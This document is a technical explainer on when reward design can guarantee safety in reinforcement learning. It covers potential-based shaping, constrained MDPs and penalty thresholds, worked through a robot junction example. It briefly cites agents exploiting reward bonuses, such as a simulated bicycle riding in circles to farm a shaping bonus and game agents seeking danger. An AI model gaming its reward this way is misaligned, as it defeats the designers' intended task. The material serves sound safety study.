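# When reward design alone can guarantee safety and when it cannot

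## Rewards, policies and what a formal guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from a numerical signal, the reward. The agent acts, its surroundings respond with a new situation and a reward, and over many repetitions a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use these methods to control robots, play games and fit language models to human judgments. The reward defines the task, but the basic method does not ensure that a well-written reward will keep the agent safe. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not guarantee that the agent will respect safety constraints during training or after deployment. Proofs of safety exist, but each holds for a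 particular notion of safety and under particular conditions.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each such move, and a distribution over starting states. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position, speed and battery charge. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example,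 if a robot's brakes weaken with use, the state must include how worn they are.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its usual form it assigns to each state a probability for each available action. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, that is, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

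G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant disasters. In the textbook chapter's example, a cart must keep a pole upright, and the reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise. A fall after K steps contributes about −γ^(K−1) to the return. At γ = 0.9 that is −0.39 for a fall ten steps away and −0.00003 for a fall a hundred steps away.

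The return is random because the environment, and sometimes the policy, is random. The standard objective is the expected return. This matters for safety because the average can be excellent even when a fixed fraction of runs end badly.

The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return from starting there and following the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

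v(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the highest average that any action can achieve for the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Grand-Clément proves what he calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs. With finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some policy that uses no memory and no randomness is optimal from every starting state. Solving the Bellman equation and choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum gives such a policy. Most theorems linking rewards to safety concern policies of this kind. A policy's optimality gap is the difference between the highest possible expected return and its own.

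### The junction example

A single-decision problem can show most of the difficulties. A robot at a junction chooses between a road and a shortcut, and then the run ends. The road gives a reward of 5 for certain. The shortcut gives a reward of 8 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls and gets 0.

The expected return of the road is 5, and that of the shortcut is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The optimal policy therefore takes the shortcut, and the robot falls one time in ten. This policy is correct for the rewards given, because a fall counts only as a missed reward of 8.

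*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check how much risk rewards like these would lead an agent to take. The designer finds the gamble that the reward values the same as a sure outcome, then asks whether people would accept that much risk. If the robot falls with probability p, the shortcut's expected reward is 8(1 − p), which equals the road's 5 at p = 0.375. The shortcut therefore stays optimal until the robot falls in three out of eight crossings. Few owners of an expensive robot would accept that risk, and even fewer would if the robot were carrying a passenger.

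### What a guarantee can be about

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a formal safety guarantee into three parts: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can take several forms, including a proof covering all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but it always holds relative to the world model. The paper also distinguishes specifications from rewards. Bounded rewards are a special case of specifications, but a system must in principle be able to satisfy a specification completely, after which nothing remains to optimise.

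In the literature on reward and safety, "safe" can mean at least five different things that a specification might require.

The weakest guarantee, policy invariance, has little to do with harm. It ensures that the extra rewards a designer adds to speed up learning don't change which policies are optimal. Researchers on reward shaping, the practice of adding such rewards, often call this a safety guarantee. Knox and colleagues warn that "safety" here means avoiding damage to learning, not protecting people or property. At the junction, extra rewards with this property leave the shortcut optimal.

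Control engineers often want stability, which means that the system settles at a desired state and returns to it after a disturbance. Their main tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and never increasing as the system moves (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*). Proving that the system reaches the desired state requires a strict decrease or a further argument. Stability alone does not guarantee a safe path to that state, since a drone can fly through a hedge and still converge on its landing pad.

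A stricter requirement is that the system never enter a failure set, a collection of states the designer has marked as unacceptable. Avoiding failure one step at a time is not enough to meet this requirement. A car moving at full speed two metres from a wall has not crashed, but no action can now prevent the crash. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. The paper defines a safe controller as one that avoids failure from every state in the kernel. The junction lies inside the kernel because the road is always available.

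In many problems, such an absolute requirement is impossible to meet or would mean giving up too much, so the designer limits expected cost instead. Each unsafe event carries a cost, and the expected (often discounted) sum of costs over a run must stay below a threshold d. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. The limit applies to the average over runs, so it is, in the words of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

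Finally, a designer may bound the probability of failure in a single run, requiring the agent to stay in safe states throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles a limit on expected cost, but two policies with the same expected cost can have different probabilities of failure. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. A policy that is unsafe for a single step in one run out of ten has an expected cost of 0.1 per run, and so does a policy that is unsafe for all 100 steps in one run out of a thousand. The probability of failure in a run is 0.1 under the first policy and 0.001 under the second.

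Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the undiscounted expected number to 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.01. This limit may be needlessly strict, since it rules out policies that fail very rarely but for a long time when they do. Wachi and colleagues also describe constraints that must hold with probability 1, which they say usually increase safety but lower the reward.

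At the junction, the robot can fall at most once per run, so with a cost of 1 per fall, the shortcut's expected cost and probability of failure are both 0.1. Whether the robot counts as "safe" depends on the requirement. Always taking the shortcut satisfies a limit of 0.2 on either measure but violates a limit of 0.05. If the robot must never fall, it must always take the road.

### Four premises behind "this reward makes the agent safe"

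Suppose a designer changes the reward values at the junction and claims that the new reward makes the robot safe. This claim depends on four premises: the reward ranks safe policies above unsafe ones, the robot's policy is optimal for that reward, the model of the world is right, and the claim covers the period in question. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

Expected return ranks every policy from best to worst. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if it loses the game. Their example of a robot that collects empty cans is closer to safety. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. If searching on a low battery yields enough cans to outweigh the penalty, the optimal policy keeps searching and the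 rescues continue. A designer also can't judge the size of a penalty by itself. As Grand-Clément notes, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a penalty of 1,000 is large or small only in comparison with the other rewards.

Published rewards have often failed at this stage. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and checked whether each reward included unsafe shaping, ranked trajectories as people would, and implied a tolerable level of risk. Most of the rewards failed, and on some checks all of them did. These were research systems from 2021 or earlier, but they were designed by specialists publishing in leading venues, which suggests that the ranking premise deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

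Even when a reward ranks the safe policy highest, training may not produce that policy. Suppose the designer rewrites the reward so that the shortcut is worth 4.9 on average and the road is worth 5. The ranking is now correct, but a policy that always takes the shortcut has an optimality gap of only 0.1, and by most machine learning standards the problem would count as very nearly solved. Trained policies are approximations, typically neural networks, so a theorem about the optimal policy does not automatically apply to them. Massiani and colleagues state that their results concern optimal controllers and leave approximation errors aside.

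In practice, engineers estimate the model's transition probabilities from data, and a policy that does well under the estimates may do badly under other probabilities, even close ones. In an extreme example from Grand-Clément, one parameter determines which of two actions leads to the good state, and a policy that is optimal at one end of the parameter's range earns no reward at the other. Such an error could easily arise at the junction, where an engineer who watches twenty crossings of the shortcut has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no falls. If she sees none, she may set the risk to zero in her model and correctly prove that the shortcut never leads to a fall in that model.

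Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, our confidence that a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to 37% after a thousand steps. One remedy, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, is to optimise for the worst case across a set of plausible models. The guarantee then still assumes that the true model is in the set, but this is a weaker assumption than that a single chosen model is correct.

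The period a guarantee covers is the easiest part of it to overlook. An agent that learns by trial and error can do harm during training, and a robot that tries the shortcut twenty times will fall at least once with probability 88%. A guarantee about the final policy does not cover those falls. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they aim at safety only after learning has converged or during training as well. Learning from a fixed set of existing data avoids the problem, since the agent does nothing in the real world until training is over. Where that is not possible, the requirement can be strict. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as areas in which researchers demand that constraints hold at every step, even during learning.

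Guarantees for the training period may involve chance both in how learning goes and in how each run goes. Under the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, every policy the agent executes keeps its expected cost below the limit, with high probability over the randomness of learning. Because the limit applies to the average cost over runs, a single run can still exceed it even when the policy satisfies the constraint.

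### Four places to put the safety requirement

Researchers disagree about where the safety requirement belongs. Some put it in the reward as a penalty for failures such as falling, and make the penalty large enough that an optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can. Others build a certificate into the reward. With a Lyapunov function, the robot earns reward at each step for moving towards its target; with a barrier function, which marks out a safe set, it earns reward for keeping clear of the set's edge. A third group uses the reward to describe the task and sets a separate constraint, such as a limit on the expected number of falls. A fourth enforces safety outside the reward with a safety filter, which replaces or blocks unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

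## Potential-based shaping guarantees unchanged behaviour, not safety

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may need a huge number of attempts to discover what earned it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave such a bonus to an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle, but did not penalize it for riding away from the goal. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

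Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the example of a short line of states with a goal at one end. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

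In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which reward bonuses can never change the optimal policy. Their theorem guarantees only this invariance, not that the optimal policy is safe.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

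F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still add 3 for a step forward, but they also subtract 3 for a step back. A round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any potential, the MDP with reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the MDP with reward R.

The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

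[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later potential except the last. After N steps the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

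This argument gives a stronger result than the theorem. As Klassen points out, the shift is the same for every policy, optimal or not, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. In fact, each policy's optimality gap is unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other additive term may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A result in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) roughly explains why. If F does not have the potential form, there are two endless trajectories from the same state along which F adds up to different totals. An adversary can then choose transition probabilities that let the agent pick between these trajectories, and a reward R that favours the one with the lower total by less than the difference in F. Adding F then reverses the agent's choice.

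The adversary can do this only if it can choose the task freely, and a designer who knows the task can often preserve the optimal policy in other ways. At the junction from the first section, a penalty of 1 for taking the shortcut lowers its expected return from 7.2 to 6.2, which is still higher than the road's 5, so the optimal policy stays the same even though the penalty is not potential-based. Jenner and colleagues examined how much a designer must know about the dynamics before the converse stops holding. A designer may know, for instance, that a robot on a grid cannot jump between distant squares. They proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as different actions could lead to any two next states that remain possible. Their result still requires the extra term to preserve the optimal policy for every reward.

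### An unsafe optimum stays unsafe

Adding a potential-based term to a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so if every optimal policy for the original reward is unsafe, every optimal policy for the shaped reward is unsafe too. This holds whether "safe" refers to stability, a failure set, an expected cost or a probability of failure, because the policies and the environment are the same. For the same reason, shaping cannot replace a safe optimal policy with an unsafe one. If a safe and an unsafe policy are tied for the best return, they remain tied.

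In the junction example, suppose the potential is 3 at the starting state and zero at the three places where a run can end: the end of the road, the far side of the shortcut and the bottom of the fall. Shaping then subtracts 3 from the value of either action. The road has a value of 2 and the shortcut 4.2, so the difference is still 2.2, and the robot still takes the shortcut and falls one time in ten. A starting potential of 300 would change neither the difference nor how often the robot falls. The same applies to a potential taken from a Lyapunov function. The shaping term may speed up learning, but it cannot add stability that the optimal policy lacks.

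### The potential at the end of a run

In the proof, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanished because the run never ended. But many runs do end, and the run at the junction ends after a single decision. Suppose the designer gives the fall a potential of −100 and all other states a potential of zero, with no discounting. The road is still worth 5. The shortcut gives a reward of 8 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise, which averages 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, so the robot now takes the road.

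The extra reward has the right form for potential-based shaping, but it steers the robot away from the shortcut only because the run ends at the fall, before the cancellation on which the theorem depends can happen. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the fallen robot stays in the ditch for ever instead of ending the run. The shaping reward for the fall is 0.9 × (−100) = −90. Every later step in the ditch earns 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10, and the discounted value of all those rewards at the moment of the fall is exactly 90. They cancel the −90, so the shortcut is optimal again. When the run ends at the fall, the robot never receives those later rewards, and the −90 acts as a failure penalty.

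*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) traced this problem to the leftover term, which depends on the final state and therefore on the agent's actions. In its example, an agent chooses between a goal that gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000 and a goal that gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the extra reward on the final step to zero does not help, because the same difference can arise one step earlier. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops in, even if a time limit cut the run off there. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when the agent only passes through it.

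The designer in the junction example must therefore choose a potential for the fall. If it is zero, the theorem applies and the robot takes the shortcut. If it is −100, the robot takes the road, but the theorem no longer applies. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) similarly concludes that the incentive to end a run in the goal state must come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

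The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimates of progress as the potential, and proves that wrong estimates can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policies. The proof assumes endless, discounted runs, but the numerical check uses a three-state problem that ends in the third state. For a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the optimal value should drop from 0.9 to −0.1 by the theorem, but the paper reports 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the potential left over at the end, discounted over two steps (γ² × 1). The optimal policy stayed the same in all four of the paper's tests, but a potential of −100 in the final state and zero elsewhere would change it, because finishing would be worth 0.9 − 81 = −80.1, while staying at the start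 for ever would be worth −1. With the final potential set to zero, the guarantee holds as stated.

### Potentials that change over time or depend on the action

Designers often revise the potential during training, for example as better estimates of the states' values become available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is harmless if the extra reward uses the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

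F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The agent gives back on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, even if the designer has changed the potential in between. The sum again reduces to a single term, −Φ(s₀, t₀). Devlin and Kudenko showed that the agent can settle on a policy before the potential settles, which some researchers had believed impossible. They illustrated the result with random potentials that never stabilise.

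In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced potentials that depend on the action, so that a designer could give advice about what to do in a state as well as about which states are good. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and its sum is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the original optimum, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing its actions. Suppose the junction's designer gives the shortcut a potential of 3 and the road a potential of zero. The shaped value of the shortcut is then 4.2, and the road's is 5. An agent that applies the correction compares 7.2 with 5 and takes the shortcut. An agent that skips it takes the road, which is safer, but only because its designer mistakenly left out the correction.

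A published method contained a mistake of this kind. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward, such as an expert's advice, into an action-dependent potential that the agent learns during training. They argued that the agent needs no correction if the potential starts at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this argument is wrong because the correction at any moment is the current potential, not the initial one. Under the method's equations, learning drives the potential towards values at which the extra reward equals the advice on average. The agent then maximises the original reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can change which policy is best.

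Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and a bad expert added 1 for every move away from it. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. With the right correction, it did, but good advice then made it learn more slowly than an agent with no advice. They proposed another method that leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of action towards the advice and reduces that bias to zero during training. If the advice were "avoid the shortcut", the robot would fall less often early in training, then return to the shortcut once the bias was gone.

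### Preserving the optimum without a potential

Newer methods preserve the optimal policies without requiring the potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Such bonuses can lead to risky behaviour. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary rewards are very rare, agents trained with one popular bonus tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". The paper reports that three earlier optimality-preserving methods did no better in this game than the unmodified bonus.

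Their own method adjusts a bonus only where it would change which actions are optimal, so the same actions must be optimal with the bonus as without it. This is consistent with the converse proved by Ng and colleagues, which concerns terms that must preserve the optimal actions in every task, because the adjustment depends on the values of actions in the particular task. In practice the agent estimates those values with neural networks, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Agents did better in Montezuma's Revenge with this method than with the plain bonus.

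The extra freedom does not help the robot at the junction. Suppose its designer adds a safety bonus of 3 for taking the road, which raises the road's value to 8 and makes it the better choice. With exact values, the method of Forbes and colleagues would cut the bonus to just under 2.2, and the shortcut would again be slightly better. Any method that preserves the optimum has to cancel a safety bonus whenever the bonus would change the robot's choice.

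Many designers use shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for simulated tasks without requiring them to be potential-based. On a task in which an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, repeated revision of the reward raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6%. On a task with lava to avoid, the model's first attempt lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. Results varied widely between training runs, and a lower success rate after a fixed amount of training does not prove that the optimal behaviour changed, since the agent may have learned more slowly. A designer who gives up the theorem may gain a great deal from an unrestricted bonus, but has no guarantee that the bonus won't do harm.

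The theorem also does not apply to a reward that replaces the original one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restricts the invariance results to methods that keep the task reward and add to it. When engineers train a language model on a reward model and then retrain that reward model, there is generally no fixed original reward whose optimal policies could be preserved.

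### Learning speed and unfinished training

Potential-based shaping is supposed to make learning faster, but the theorem does not promise that it will. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include that potential. This is a helpful way to think about invariance. A potential is a first guess about the value of each state, and with enough experience a learning algorithm that converges will correct any first guess. (The equivalence breaks down for potentials that change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko showed, although the invariance does not.)

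Even a potential that exactly matches the true optimal values can be useless in practice. Müller and Kudenko tested one on a 25-by-25 grid, where every optimal action earned a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. An agent whose value estimates started at 0.01 quickly learned the route, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 1 had to try every action before they could tell which was best, while those that started at −1 tended to stick with whichever poor action they had tried early on.

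The perfect potential is 7.2 at the junction, where the robot starts. With this shaping, the shortcut is worth 0 and the road −2.2. The robot can immediately tell that the shortcut has the higher value, so it learns sooner to take the route that puts it in the ditch.

The theorem also does not determine which policy the agent will have when training stops. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but an agent trained with shaping and one trained without it for the same number of steps can stop at different places in that ranking. The shaped agent may well be safer, both during training and afterwards, but an engineer can only establish this by measuring it, and the advantage may disappear with further training.

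Some algorithms do not aim at the highest return alone. They add a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of actions, or subtract a charge for departing from a reference policy, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Neither term involves the reward, so shaping still shifts every policy's score by the same −Φ(s₀) and leaves the best policy unchanged. The formula for that policy confirms it. With a charge of weight β, the optimal probability of an action is proportional to

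π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where π_ref is the reference policy and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing optimally, later charges included. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action. All the probabilities acquire the same factor, exp(−Φ(s)/β), which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1.

With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses between the two actions at random, the robot takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 90%, and falls in about 9% of runs. Doubling all the rewards would raise the probability of taking the shortcut to almost 99%, though it would make no difference to an agent that only maximises return. Shaping with a potential that is zero wherever a run ends changes neither the probability of taking the shortcut nor the rate of falls.

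## The case for relying on a large enough penalty

A designer who wants the robot at the junction to take the road has to make that the optimal policy, usually by adding a penalty for failure. If the robot gets −p for a fall instead of 0, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × p, or 7.2 − 0.1p. This is less than the road's 5 whenever p is above 22. With a penalty of 23, the optimal policy takes the road and never falls. Raising the penalty to 23,000 changes neither the policy nor its reward of 5, because the robot never incurs the penalty.

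Engineers often choose such penalties by trial and error. In longer tasks, it isn't obvious that any finite penalty is enough, or that a very large one leaves performance on the task intact. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy avoids failure forever and earns the highest return possible without failing. On this view, a designer can use any standard learning algorithm without a separate constraint.

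### Why a reward can express "never fail"

A requirement never to fail covers the whole future, whereas a reward is given one step at a time. The viability kernel lets us express the requirement as a condition on each action. From any state in the kernel, at least one action leads to another state in the kernel, while from any state outside it, failure is eventually unavoidable. A policy that starts in the kernel therefore avoids failure forever exactly when it never takes an action that leads out of the kernel.

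Restricting the task to the kernel turns a rule about trajectories into a rule about single actions. Massiani and colleagues point out that the constrained task is an ordinary MDP whose states are those of the kernel and whose actions are those that stay in it. The penalty only has to make actions that leave the kernel unattractive.

The designer only has to mark the crash as a failure, without knowing where the kernel lies. The Bellman equation then propagates the penalty back to the moment the crash became unavoidable. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty gives states outside the kernel a negative value and leaves those inside at zero, so solving the problem shows which states are in the kernel.

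### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a deterministic environment, in which the current state and action fix the next state. The run must start inside the kernel, since no reward can prevent a failure that is already unavoidable. There must also be a number T such that, from any state outside the kernel, failure follows within T steps whatever the agent does. The threshold in discrete time is then

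p* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_exit − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_out is the highest reward available in any state outside the kernel. R_exit is the highest reward for an action that leads to a state outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent behaves as well as it can without ever failing.

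The proof pushes the value of every state outside the kernel below the value of every state inside it, with an allowance for the reward of the step that crosses the boundary. An agent outside the kernel collects at most R_out for T + 1 steps and pays p after at most T steps. Its value is therefore at most

R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^T

and raising p lowers this bound without limit. Inside the kernel, an agent can always choose a safe policy and pay nothing, so no penalty can push a value there below V_min. Once p exceeds p*,

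R_exit + γ × (highest value outside) < R_stay + γ × V_min

The left side is the most that leaving the kernel can be worth, and the right side is the least that staying can be worth if the agent then acts optimally and safely.

Any policy that starts in the kernel and eventually fails must leave the kernel for good at some step. If we replace that action and everything after it with the best safe behaviour, the return up to that step stays the same and the return from then on is strictly higher, so the original policy was not optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore safe. Safe policies incur no penalty, so the best of them is the one with the highest return on the original task, and setting the penalty far above the threshold does not change which policies are optimal.

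### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty can arrive T steps after the mistake that made it unavoidable, and discounting multiplies it by γ^T over that delay. The formula therefore divides the penalty by γ^T. At a discount factor of 0.99, this makes the penalty about 2.7 times larger if failure can come 100 steps after the mistake, and about 23,000 times larger if it can come 1,000 steps after.

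Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take the worst case, in which a safe agent may earn nothing while a doomed one earns 1 at every step. The thresholds are then:

| Longest time to failure (T) | Factor 1/γ^T at γ = 0.99 | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 1.1 | 13 |
| 100 steps | 2.7 | 177 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

In the top row, the agent fails as soon as it leaves the kernel. Massiani and colleagues conclude from this dependence that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. A designer who penalises the moment when a car can no longer stop in time, instead of the collision, needs a much smaller penalty, but she has to know part of the kernel's boundary to do this.

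Making the agent more far-sighted also lowers the threshold penalty, but only up to a point. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point a second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point a second during the fall and then breaks. If the drive to the far end takes five seconds and the fall takes one, the threshold is about 59 for an agent that discounts over a time scale of 0.2 seconds, and about 4.4 for a time scale of one second. At ten seconds it rises to 5.4, because the agent gives more weight to losses later in the drive. With hardly any discounting it approaches 6, because falling avoids five seconds of losses and adds one second of gains.

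The penalty needed to guarantee safety depends on the task reward as much as on the dynamics. Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite received a reward of 1 at its target state and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could also collect that reward on the way to a crash. A reward function that subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of 136. A designer can therefore lower the threshold by not rewarding states from which failure is unavoidable and not subtracting reward for ordinary safe operation.

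Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reached almost the same threshold by a shorter argument. In their version, an agent that fails stays in the unsafe state and pays C at every later step. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action always leads to failure within H steps. The optimal policy then takes only safe actions if

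C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

After an unsafe action, the agent can earn r_max for at most H steps and then receives a penalty of C at every step forever, while after a safe action it can earn at least r_min at every step forever. The condition makes the total for the safe action larger. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 101 (the step out of the kernel and 100 more), C must exceed 1.76 per step. A penalty of 1.76 at every step has the same discounted value as a single penalty of 176, compared with 177 in the table.

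### Rare failures and the Minmax penalty

The junction doesn't meet the theorem's first premise, because the shortcut's outcome is random. A penalty still works there, since the road's outcome is certain, but how large it must be depends on the probability of a fall. If the shortcut leads to a fall with probability q, the penalty must exceed (8(1 − q) − 5)/q. This threshold is 22 when q is one in ten, 2,992 when it is one in a thousand and about 3 million when it is one in a million. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite penalty is large enough for every possible q.

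*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) studies penalties for environments with random outcomes. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. A policy is "safe" if it reaches unsafe end states with the lowest achievable probability, which may be greater than zero.

They relate this penalty to two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest number of steps that a run can be expected to last. The controllability C (a different quantity from the per-step cost above) is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. A long run gives the agent more reward to gain by taking risks, and a small C means that a safer choice may reduce the expected penalty only slightly. An earlier version of the work gave the penalty as

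(R_max − R_min) × D/C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards, and presented this as an exact bound. Any larger penalty would make the optimal policy safe, and any smaller one would make it unsafe, whatever the task rewards.

The junction shows that the second half of this claim is wrong. Every run there lasts one step, and the two actions differ by 0.1 in the probability of a fall. With rewards between 0 and 8, the formula gives 8 × 1/0.1 = 80. The penalty needs to be largest when the road pays 0 and the shortcut pays 8 if the robot gets across. The shortcut's expected reward is then 7.2 − 0.1p, where p is the penalty, so any penalty above 72 makes the road better. The formula's result is too high because it uses the full 8 for the shortcut, which the robot collects only nine times in ten. A penalty of 75 is below the supposedly exact bound but still keeps the robot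 on the road for every reward in the range. For the junction's actual rewards, a penalty of 23 is enough.

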